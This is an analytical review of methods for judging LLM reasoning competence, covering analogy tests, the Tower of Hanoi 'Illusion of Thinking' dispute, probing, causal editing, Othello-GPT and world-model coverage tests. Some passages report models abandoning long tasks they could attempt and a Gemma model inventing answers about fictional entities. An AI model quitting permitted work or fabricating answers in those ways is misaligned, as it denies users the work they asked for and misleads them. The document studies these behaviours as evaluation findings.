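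In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled problems also require counting. A model has to work out each letter's position to move two places in an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models of the time counted badly. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People have to keep track of steps too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so the extra demand may hardly affect them.

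If the model failed because it had trouble counting, it should recover when a tool does the counting. Webb and colleagues let a version of GPT-4 write and run computer code, and report that it could then solve the scrambled problems. This seems a fair way to remove the counting difficulty, because the program can look up a letter's position but the model still has to make the analogy by inferring from the example that the last letter should move forward two places.

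If difficulty with counting explains the failures, models should also solve problems in which a letter moves only one place, even in a scrambled alphabet, because these require little counting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models were generally quite accurate when asked for the letter just before or after a given one in each invented alphabet. If a model can do this but still fails a one-step analogy, counting is a poor explanation for the failure. An evaluator should therefore report results on one-step and two-step problems separately.

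The critics were right that the original success did not carry over to unfamiliar alphabets when the models worked without tools. Their broader conclusion, that the models could not reason by analogy in general, is weaker because GPT-4 could find the rules once it had help with the counting. Webb and colleagues' claim still holds if it is narrowed to mention the tool. These models are now old, so the dispute is more useful as an example of method than as a guide to current systems.

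### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a more ambitious argument from failure, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

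Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. With seven or eight, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse, and with a few more it was close to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although most still had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but accuracy collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

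The reply that became famous fastest was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its criticisms was correct. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not solving it.

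Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens in the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks require roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 require 82,000, so a 64,000-token limit should cause a collapse at 13 disks. But the models collapsed before nine. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were stopping before they reached the limit. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

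To avoid the need for a long answer, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though in too few trials for firm statistics. The Tower of Hanoi is also a textbook programming exercise, so a model may have seen the program many times. The result shows that the models could produce the algorithm, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether they could carry it out. In Shojaee and colleagues' own experiment, giving the models the algorithm did not help, which suggests they already knew it. Both experiments are therefore evidence that the difficulty lay in carrying out the algorithm.

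Shojaee and colleagues at Apple answered their critics in a revised paper, which dropped the impossible river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks. In the Tower of Hanoi solutions, the first error usually came within about the first 100 of more than 1,000 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 with eight disks. A model that only runs out of space should write correct moves until it stops, so a shortage of space cannot explain these errors. Accuracy on River Crossing still collapsed after the correction, starting at three pairs. The solution for three pairs has only 11 moves, which would fit within any plausible output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few such puzzles in training.

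A model that picks tokens partly at random is likely to make an unlucky choice somewhere among thousands, so bad luck was another possible explanation for the failures. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 always take its highest-scoring token. The failures persisted, and the model solved none of the eight-disk problems, whereas it had solved 18.2 percent of them with random choice.

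### What the reruns found

Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning tested explanations that the first exchange had left open. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) ran six models on Tower of Hanoi problems and separated failures in which the model gave up, saying the task was too long, from failures in which it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up accounted for 73.4 percent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in the Apple study, but only 10.7 percent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

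A model that gives up might have failed anyway. To test this, Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. They trained it on problems with an even number of disks and tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63 to 34 percent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, or from one to two of the 30 problems.

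The same training raised accuracy on an unrelated problem, finding the shortest path through a small grid, from 3.3 to 30 percent. But a second copy of the model, trained on correct solutions with the complaints left in, reached 23.3 percent, so most of that gain came from training on correct solutions. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models sometimes give up on problems they could solve. That may be true of some models, but for GPT-OSS-20B with seven disks, removing much of the reluctance led to almost no additional correct solutions.

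Raju and Netrapalli offer a better-supported explanation of the collapse in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026). At each step of a long repetitive task, a model should attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it does this slightly inaccurately, and that the small errors build up as the task gets longer. The model writes a wrong token when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

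Their formula needs only two numbers besides c, the length of the task. One is r, a measure of the noise, and the other is q, roughly the number of directions in which the error can push the output. The spread of the error in each direction grows in proportion to c. Accuracy is then the probability that the sum of q squared standard normal variables stays below q/(rc²). When q is 2, this simplifies to

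accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 percent for a task of length 50, 63 percent for 100, 22 percent for 200 and 6 percent for 400. A small, constant level of noise can therefore produce nearly perfect accuracy on short tasks and a steep drop on longer ones. An evaluator who saw only the drop might think the model had suddenly stopped reasoning, although its method had not changed.

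Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. They also gave the models an explicit rule for choosing which disk to move each time. Accuracy fell as it had in the Apple study, and the formula fitted this decline well. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted when they made it follow one fixed method.

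A good fit does not prove that attention errors are the cause, because other kinds of accumulating error could give a similar curve. But if models do lose track of which digit is which, labelling every digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, in which the power of x marks a digit's place. Flash then did better on multiplication than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had done with an ordinary prompt. Raju and Netrapalli did not try a comparable change on the Tower of Hanoi, so this test supports the explanation only for multiplication.

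*LEAD* (2026) describes a way to run it on the puzzle. The model receives only the current position of the disks and has to give one move and the resulting position. This removes the accumulated text and shows whether the model went wrong in choosing the move or in updating the position. If accumulated errors caused the failure, the model should be about as accurate on move 200 as on move 2 under these conditions.

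"The Illusion of Thinking" still shows that the reasoning models of 2025 could not carry out long sequences of simple steps without error, even when given the method, and that some also failed on a short puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found sharp collapses on a set of nine puzzles, so the pattern is not limited to Apple's experiment. The evidence that reasoning itself collapses at a threshold is much weaker, because steadily accumulating errors would produce the same curve. The output limit, however, explains none of the failures with seven or eight disks. Accumulated error is an auxiliary factor, and so excuses the models, if the claim is that they understand the Tower of Hanoi, but not if the claim is that they can carry out 255 moves unaided.

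### Supplying one step at a time

Both disputes concerned one suspected constraint at a time, but a task with many steps may have several weak points. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google researchers, present a way to test them all. Their test, CADET, is a set of ten tasks with pictures and videos, divided into 46 smaller ones. For example, to put photographs from different viewpoints in the order they were taken, a model may first have to work out where each camera stood. If it gets the order wrong, it may be bad at judging time or only at judging viewpoints.

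The researchers ask the model for the final answer under three conditions: with no answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, with correct answers, and with wrong ones. If correct answers help a lot, the model was failing mainly at the earlier steps. If they hardly help, the model probably lacks the ability the final step requires.

Supplying the earlier steps raised the average accuracy of 12 leading models from 41 to 72 percent on the tasks that CADET classes as cognitive, removing about 54 percent of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72 to 75 percent of the errors remained with the same help. Much of the models' trouble with cognitive tasks came from what they had to see or locate first, but someone who looked only at the unaided scores would have called reasoning their weakest area.

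The step a model does worst when tested on each separately is often not the one that most limits its final accuracy. In one six-step task, giving the model the answer to a single step raised final accuracy from 27 to 65 percent, which cut the failure rate by 52 percent. The model had done worse on a different step when tested on it separately. On average, supplying the answer to only the most useful step gave 84 percent of the improvement that came from supplying the answers to all of them.

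The wrong answers act as a control. Surprisingly, 10 of the 12 models did better on cognitive tasks with wrong answers to the earlier steps than with no answers, probably because even a false answer shows the model which steps to consider. If so, some of the benefit of correct answers also comes from this hint, and the 54 percent probably overstates how many errors came from mistakes in the earlier steps. A fair diagnosis would compare correct answers with a prompt that names the steps but leaves their answers blank.

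Removing a constraint can also strengthen the evidence that a model lacks an ability. Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *RoboQuest*, had five current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control a robot in simulated kitchens. The robot had to find hidden objects, turn things over to read their labels, or discover by trial how a container opens. The best model succeeded in only 23 percent of 500 attempts. To check whether poor control of the robot arm explained the failures, Liu and colleagues told the three most successful models where everything was and tested the physical actions separately. The models could carry out most of them. In the full tasks, poor control accounted for only a minority of the failures, and the models often stopped searching before they had seen the evidence they needed.

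## Test whether the internal structure is used

The tests described so far change the question, the prompt or the tools. An evaluator with access to a model's weights can also train a probe on its activations, and the probe can sometimes read the fact that the model got wrong. If the model uses that fact when it answers, the error probably arose at a later step. Otherwise, the probe's success is weak evidence of what the model can do.

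*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on tasks where a grammatical property, such as verb tense, either mattered or didn't. Probes could read the property about equally well in both cases. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the information comes from the model, and then whether the model needs it and responds to it.

### Does the information come from the model or the probe?

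*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags.

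Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on real tags and 92.8 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the first could have memorised nearly everything. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe found the property or exploited something else.

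However, low selectivity suggests, but does not prove, that a probe is learning the task by itself. To memorise a random tag, a probe must identify the word, and it gets that information from the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, although another test suggested that it could learn very little by itself.

A second baseline is a copy of the network with random weights. Even an untrained network passes on much of its input, so a probe may do well on it too. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the information easier to read.

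A probe can also pass both checks by detecting something that only correlates with the intended property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a LLaMA model. The probes were right 72 to 97 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the original statements. The best protection against this is to test a probe on cases where the intended property and the correlated feature don't occur together.

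A probe that passes all these checks shows that the trained model makes the information available, but a failure shows much less, because the model may be able to use information that a simple probe can't extract. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child following the clues in a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow them, an adult surely can, but an adult may also succeed where the child gets stuck.

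### Removing the information

If a model needs some piece of information, it should do worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Deleting hundreds of directions harms the model regardless of what they encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

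BERT's word accuracy was 94 percent before any deletion. It was this high because the model could see the word it had to predict.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
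| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could detect where phrases began in BERT's internal representations far better than chance, yet removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties they tested, how well a probe detected a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it affected BERT's predictions. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, but only by about one point. Whether a model uses some information can therefore depend on the task.

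Deletion may also remove more than the experimenter intended. To check, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the last step of the model. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent for detailed parts of speech, so most of the damage came from losing that information. It recovered to only 73.8 percent for the grammatical links between words, which suggests that other information was also lost.

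Many researchers delete only the single direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is unsafe. Suppose a network stores the same value y in two places, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the model uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model never needed y.

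Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. A transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy on that task when Jiang deleted one direction, yet a newly trained probe could still read the depth perfectly. Mamba, a pretrained network of another design, had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. It lost only 0.02 percent of its accuracy when he deleted one direction, but almost all of it when he deleted every direction from which a linear probe could read the answer. Training a new probe after the first deletion takes little effort and would have shown in both cases that the information was still there.

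If removing the information does much more damage than random deletion, and a new probe confirms that the information is gone, then the model relies on it or on something entangled with it. If removing it does no damage, the model probably doesn't use the information at that layer in a form a linear probe can read. The model may have used the information at an earlier layer, or it may store it in a more complicated form. It may also have a second mechanism that produces the same answer. Yetman compares this last case to a house hit by lightning during a grease fire, where either one alone would have burned it down.

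### Othello-GPT

A stricter test is to change the information instead of removing it, and to predict how the output should change. Almost any damage can lower a model's accuracy, but random damage is very unlikely to make it give the right answer to a different question. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) define a model's competence this way in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. In "the chickens cross the road", the verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, so editing the model's representation of the subject from plural to singular should change "cross" to "crosses", while editing its representation of irrelevant properties should leave the verb unchanged. Competence is the average agreement between the model's answers under such edits and the answers a correct account of the task would predict.

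The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as E3 or D6. They trained the model only to predict legal next moves, and never gave it the rules or showed it a board.

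After training, the model's top-rated move was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening at C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares, hardly better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent at the model's best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. But Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that such a probe could, in the extreme case, extract the list of moves and replay the game itself.

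The editing experiment by Li and colleagues addresses this worry. They chose one square, say E6 with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They repeated this in each later layer, because the model would otherwise have restored the old board from information they had not edited. If the model uses this internal board to choose its moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

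After the edit, the model's predictions nearly always matched the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N highest-rated moves and counted the legal moves it had missed plus the illegal ones it had included. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board before the edit and 0.12 after it. On 1,000 further boards that cannot arise in legal play, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially convincing because no training game could have shown the model what to do on those boards.

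Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed only because they were trained to read the wrong quantity. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc that stays black therefore switches label after every move. When the researchers trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent.

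This discovery also made editing much simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding a different vector erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Because the edits are so simple, there is little reason to suspect that a sophisticated probe, rather than the model, computed the board state.

The board representation doesn't fully explain the model's play. From about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. A growing share of the empty squares are legal moves as the board fills up, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has several circuits for the same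 job. How much of the game depends on the board representation, and how much on a collection of local rules, is a separate question from whether the model uses the representation at all.

A successful edit shows that the model responds to the represented information on the inputs tested. But the edit may act through a pathway that is normally dormant, as Jiang notes, citing Makelov and colleagues. An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the method may be faulty. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a test that swapped activations between runs to find out whether language models work out intermediate sums before they start writing. The swap seemed to have no effect, but the same method later failed its positive control, a case in which it should have found an effect, so the null result was inconclusive.

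### Intermediate results that the output does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear example of readable information that a model did not use in the expected way. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. For N = 255 and B = 16, both digits are 15. The textbook formula for digit D, counting from 0 at the right, is

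answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. The models answered 99.83 percent of new combinations correctly. Linear probes could also read the steps of the formula at the position in the prompt that holds D. They recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96 percent of the variation in N / B^D. It looked as if the models were following the formula.

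Probes could already read much of this information from an untrained network's activations, which was the first hint that the trained model might not use it. Darade and Thorat then tested what the output receives from the position holding D by replacing the signals on that route with signals from another run. If the route carried N / B^D, signals from a run with a different N should have changed the answer. They never did, and neither did signals from a run with a different B. When only D differed, 99.84 percent of the answers switched to the other run's answer. The route therefore carried only information about which digit to find.

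A search for the most important connections supported the same conclusion. About a fifth of the connections were enough for 93.4 percent accuracy, and they mostly kept N, B and D separate until near the output. Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to the route they tested, so the formula's steps might still play some part elsewhere. The models could clearly do the task, so their unused intermediate results are evidence only against one explanation of how they did it.

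### A general rule behind memorised answers

In the opposite case, a network contains a working method before it can use it reliably. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37.

The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. In the simplest version, 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn and 37/113 of the next, which is the position of 37. The network does this at several frequencies ω, each a whole multiple of 2π/113. From the sines and cosines of the two inputs, it computes the cosine of their sum:

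cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb).

It gets the sine in a similar way. For every possible answer c, it then computes cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. At any one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. But a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so adding the scores across frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

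This is a case of grokking, which the researchers divide into three phases: memorisation, growth of the rotation circuit, and cleanup. During the second phase, the network still answered new sums poorly, although the circuit was growing steadily. Its answers became accurate only in the last phase, as training removed the memorised answers. To track memorisation and the circuit separately, the researchers measured the network's performance without the circuit's frequencies, when it had to rely on memory, and with only those frequencies.

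Interference from memorised answers explains the delay. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), these answers add noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm until the last phase of training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how the general circuit eventually displaces the memorising one, because training penalises large weights and the general circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers.

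This is the clearest case of internal structure developing before performance improves. Late in the second phase, the network had a general method, but memorised answers interfered with its output. An evaluator who tested only new sums would have concluded that the network had no such method. Removing the interference shows directly that it did, so the failure has an auxiliary cause.

Reaching such a verdict about a large language model is much harder. The researchers could recognise the partly formed circuit because they had already worked out the finished one. They also knew the correct algorithm and had a network that did nothing else. Even in that network, the competence did not appear at a single moment, because the circuit formed gradually. Early in the second phase, the circuit would have been too weak to give good answers even without interference.

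### Prominent and faint features

The easiest structures to find are not always the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to compute two properties of its input. The easy property required only a weighted sum of the inputs, and the hard one required a more complicated calculation. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50 percent of the variation in the activations and the hard one only about 5 percent.

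Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn easy properties first. It narrowed when the researchers taught the network the hard property first. Hard properties can also be computed in more than one way. To tell whether exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on, a network can detect "A without B" and "B without A", or it can detect "A or B" and rule out "both". Each method leaves a different internal trace, so a network that mixes methods spreads the signal across several weaker traces.

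Most tools for exploring activations pick out the largest patterns, so this bias can mislead an evaluator. They may conclude that a simple property explains most of the model's behaviour because it shows up strongly, or that the model hardly computes a complex one because it shows up faintly. In this experiment, the network was equally reliable on both. The bias can also distort comparisons between networks. By a standard measure of similarity, a network that had learned both properties looked much like one that had learned only the simple property, and very unlike one that had learned only the complex one.

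Causal interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually intervene on features their tools have already found. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms, making one of several look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then asking which parts the known features don't explain.

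Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer using it can add and multiply correctly even though every intermediate result looks like noise. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and training probably pushes networks towards simpler formats. But homomorphic encryption shows that a system can be fully competent without any structure that an ordinary probe could read.

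### Correct answers that models encode but do not give

Recent studies have found many cases where a probe does better than the model it reads. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, tested Llama and Qwen models on pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On questions of syntax, probes of the last layer scored 97 percent. When asked which sentence was better, the models averaged 56.1 percent, little above chance.

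He and colleagues treat the probe's score as a reliable measure of competence, which claims too much. Their probes learned from labelled examples, while the models got only a question. They corrected for what a probe could learn from random vectors but did not intervene to test whether the models use the distinction. Their comparison with the chat versions of the same models is better evidence. Training to follow instructions hardly changed the probes' scores but clearly improved the models' own answers about grammar, as one would expect if the models already had the information and learned to report it.

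Sometimes a model loses the correct answer only at the last step. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises and always answered yes. A probe trained only on arguments of other logical forms separated valid arguments from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid argument gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

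The model's own scores for "yes" and "no" contained almost the same information as a probe, so a probe wasn't really necessary. "Yes" usually outscored "no" by more when the argument was valid, with an AUC of 0.887. But "yes" scored higher on every question, so the model never answered "no". When the researchers moved the cut-off, accuracy rose to 81 percent. They needed labelled examples to find the new cut-off, but adjusting a single number cannot teach a model logic. The model could therefore tell most valid arguments from invalid ones, but its answers didn't show this because the original cut-off was badly placed.

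A similar gap in medicine is harder to interpret. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases written by physicians with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1 percent of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. AUC covers every possible cut-off, whereas the share of hazards caught depends on how readily the model flags a case as hazardous. A fairer comparison would set the probe to give as many false alarms as the model and then count the hazards each one caught. The gap may well remain large. The paper also reports that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, so we don't know whether the model can use this information when it answers.

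*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a case in which such a route seems to be missing or very weak. Probes on a Gemma model's activations perfectly distinguished questions about real people or things from questions about invented ones, yet the model usually made up answers about the invented ones. A Qwen model declined to answer those questions about 40 percent of the time, and a Llama model declined reliably. In both Gemma and Llama, the direction that separated real from invented was almost at right angles to the one associated with refusing, so Llama must have used some other path. An evaluator who had seen only the probes and these directions could not have predicted which model would make things up. A developer could use a probe on Gemma to warn users, but that would be an ability of the combined system rather than of Gemma alone.

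## Test whether the internal structure covers the task

A model can use an internal structure that works for only part of its task. Edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves as predicted, but such edits test the structure only on the positions the experimenter chooses. An evaluator also needs to know the structure's coverage, which is the share of the task's cases that it handles correctly and consistently.

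*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests of coverage for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Othello is one such domain. Another is a street map, where the state is the driver's current intersection and destination, and each turn leads to a new state.

### Why nearly perfect next steps prove little

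Researchers often check a model's internal "world model" by counting how many of the model's next steps are legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that always accepts exactly the legal next steps has recovered the rules completely. But a model can come very close to this standard without having recovered any of the rules.

Their example is cumulative Connect-4, a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the height of each column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a "model" that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, would get a nearly perfect score. Each column has 1,001 possible heights and is full at only one of them, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent, of states, and in those states any move is legal.

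Longer sequences expose the problem. Suppose column 3 has room for two more disks on one board and five on another, and the boards are otherwise alike and far from full. Any single move is legal on both, but a third disk in column 3 is legal only on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that some such sequence exists for any two states that really differ, but it may be hard to find by chance. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that tells them apart has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

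### Compression and distinction

The two tests by Vafa and colleagues compare which continuations a model accepts after two different histories. In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, as when two routes with the same destination reach the same corner, so the model should accept the same continuations after each. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, so the model should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

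To state this exactly, let W(q) be the set of continuations that are really legal from state q, and M(s) the set that the model accepts after history s. In most of the experiments, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. For histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂, the true boundary B contains the shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. The model's boundary B′ contains the shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

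recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B′|,

where the vertical bars count the members of a set and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

In the compression test, there are no real differences between the two histories, so B is empty and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model treats the two histories alike and 0 if it makes any distinction between them. The random Connect-4 player scores 1 on this test because it treats all boards alike, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. A model therefore has to do well on both tests.

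### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training data did not include the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model learned from the shortest routes between points, a second from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

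All three models did worse on the new tests than on the usual measures, where they did extremely well. For pairs of points not in the training data, nearly 100 percent of their next turns were legal and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid. The first model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations in more than 90 percent of cases.

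| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The last four columns come from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, with a set probability at each step, while keeping the destination within reach. A driver with a map would find a new route, but the first two models mostly failed to. Routes in the shortest-route data average roughly 40 directions, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, about two-thirds of routes would have no detour. That is close to the 69 percent that remained valid, which suggests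 a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

The training of these two models may partly explain their low distinction recall. They learned to give short routes, so they may reject a legal turn because it would lengthen the route rather than because their map is wrong. This doesn't explain why they treated the same place differently depending on how they had reached it, or why they gave illegal directions after a detour.

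The random-walk model is harder to judge. It captured every real difference in the test, and 97 percent of its routes stayed valid when half of its turns were replaced. Yet it failed the compression test for half of the states. That test is strict, since a pair of histories fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations gets a different verdict. The model scored 100 percent when the researchers compared only the next turn, because its errors appeared further along the route.

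Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their program started from the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route allowed it. When a model gave an impossible direction, the program added the false street that would make the largest number of the following directions work. The random-walk model's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes in using an accurate internal map.

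The program behind the drawing has to assume that the model has one fixed map, so the drawing isn't necessarily a picture of the model's internals. The experiment does show that no map close to the real one fits the routes. The probe's success is compatible with this, because a model can encode the current intersection while other traces of the journey also influence its next directions. A probe trained to read the intersection ignores those traces.

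### The verdict depends on the training data

The same tests distinguish two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. Vafa and colleagues report that the two look similar on the older measures. The version trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression and 100 percent on distinction recall. When the researchers replaced half of its moves with random legal ones, 99 percent of its games stayed legal. The championship version scored zero on compression and 27 percent on distinction recall. Replacing 1 percent of its moves reduced its share of legal games from 100 to 66 percent, and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 5 percent.

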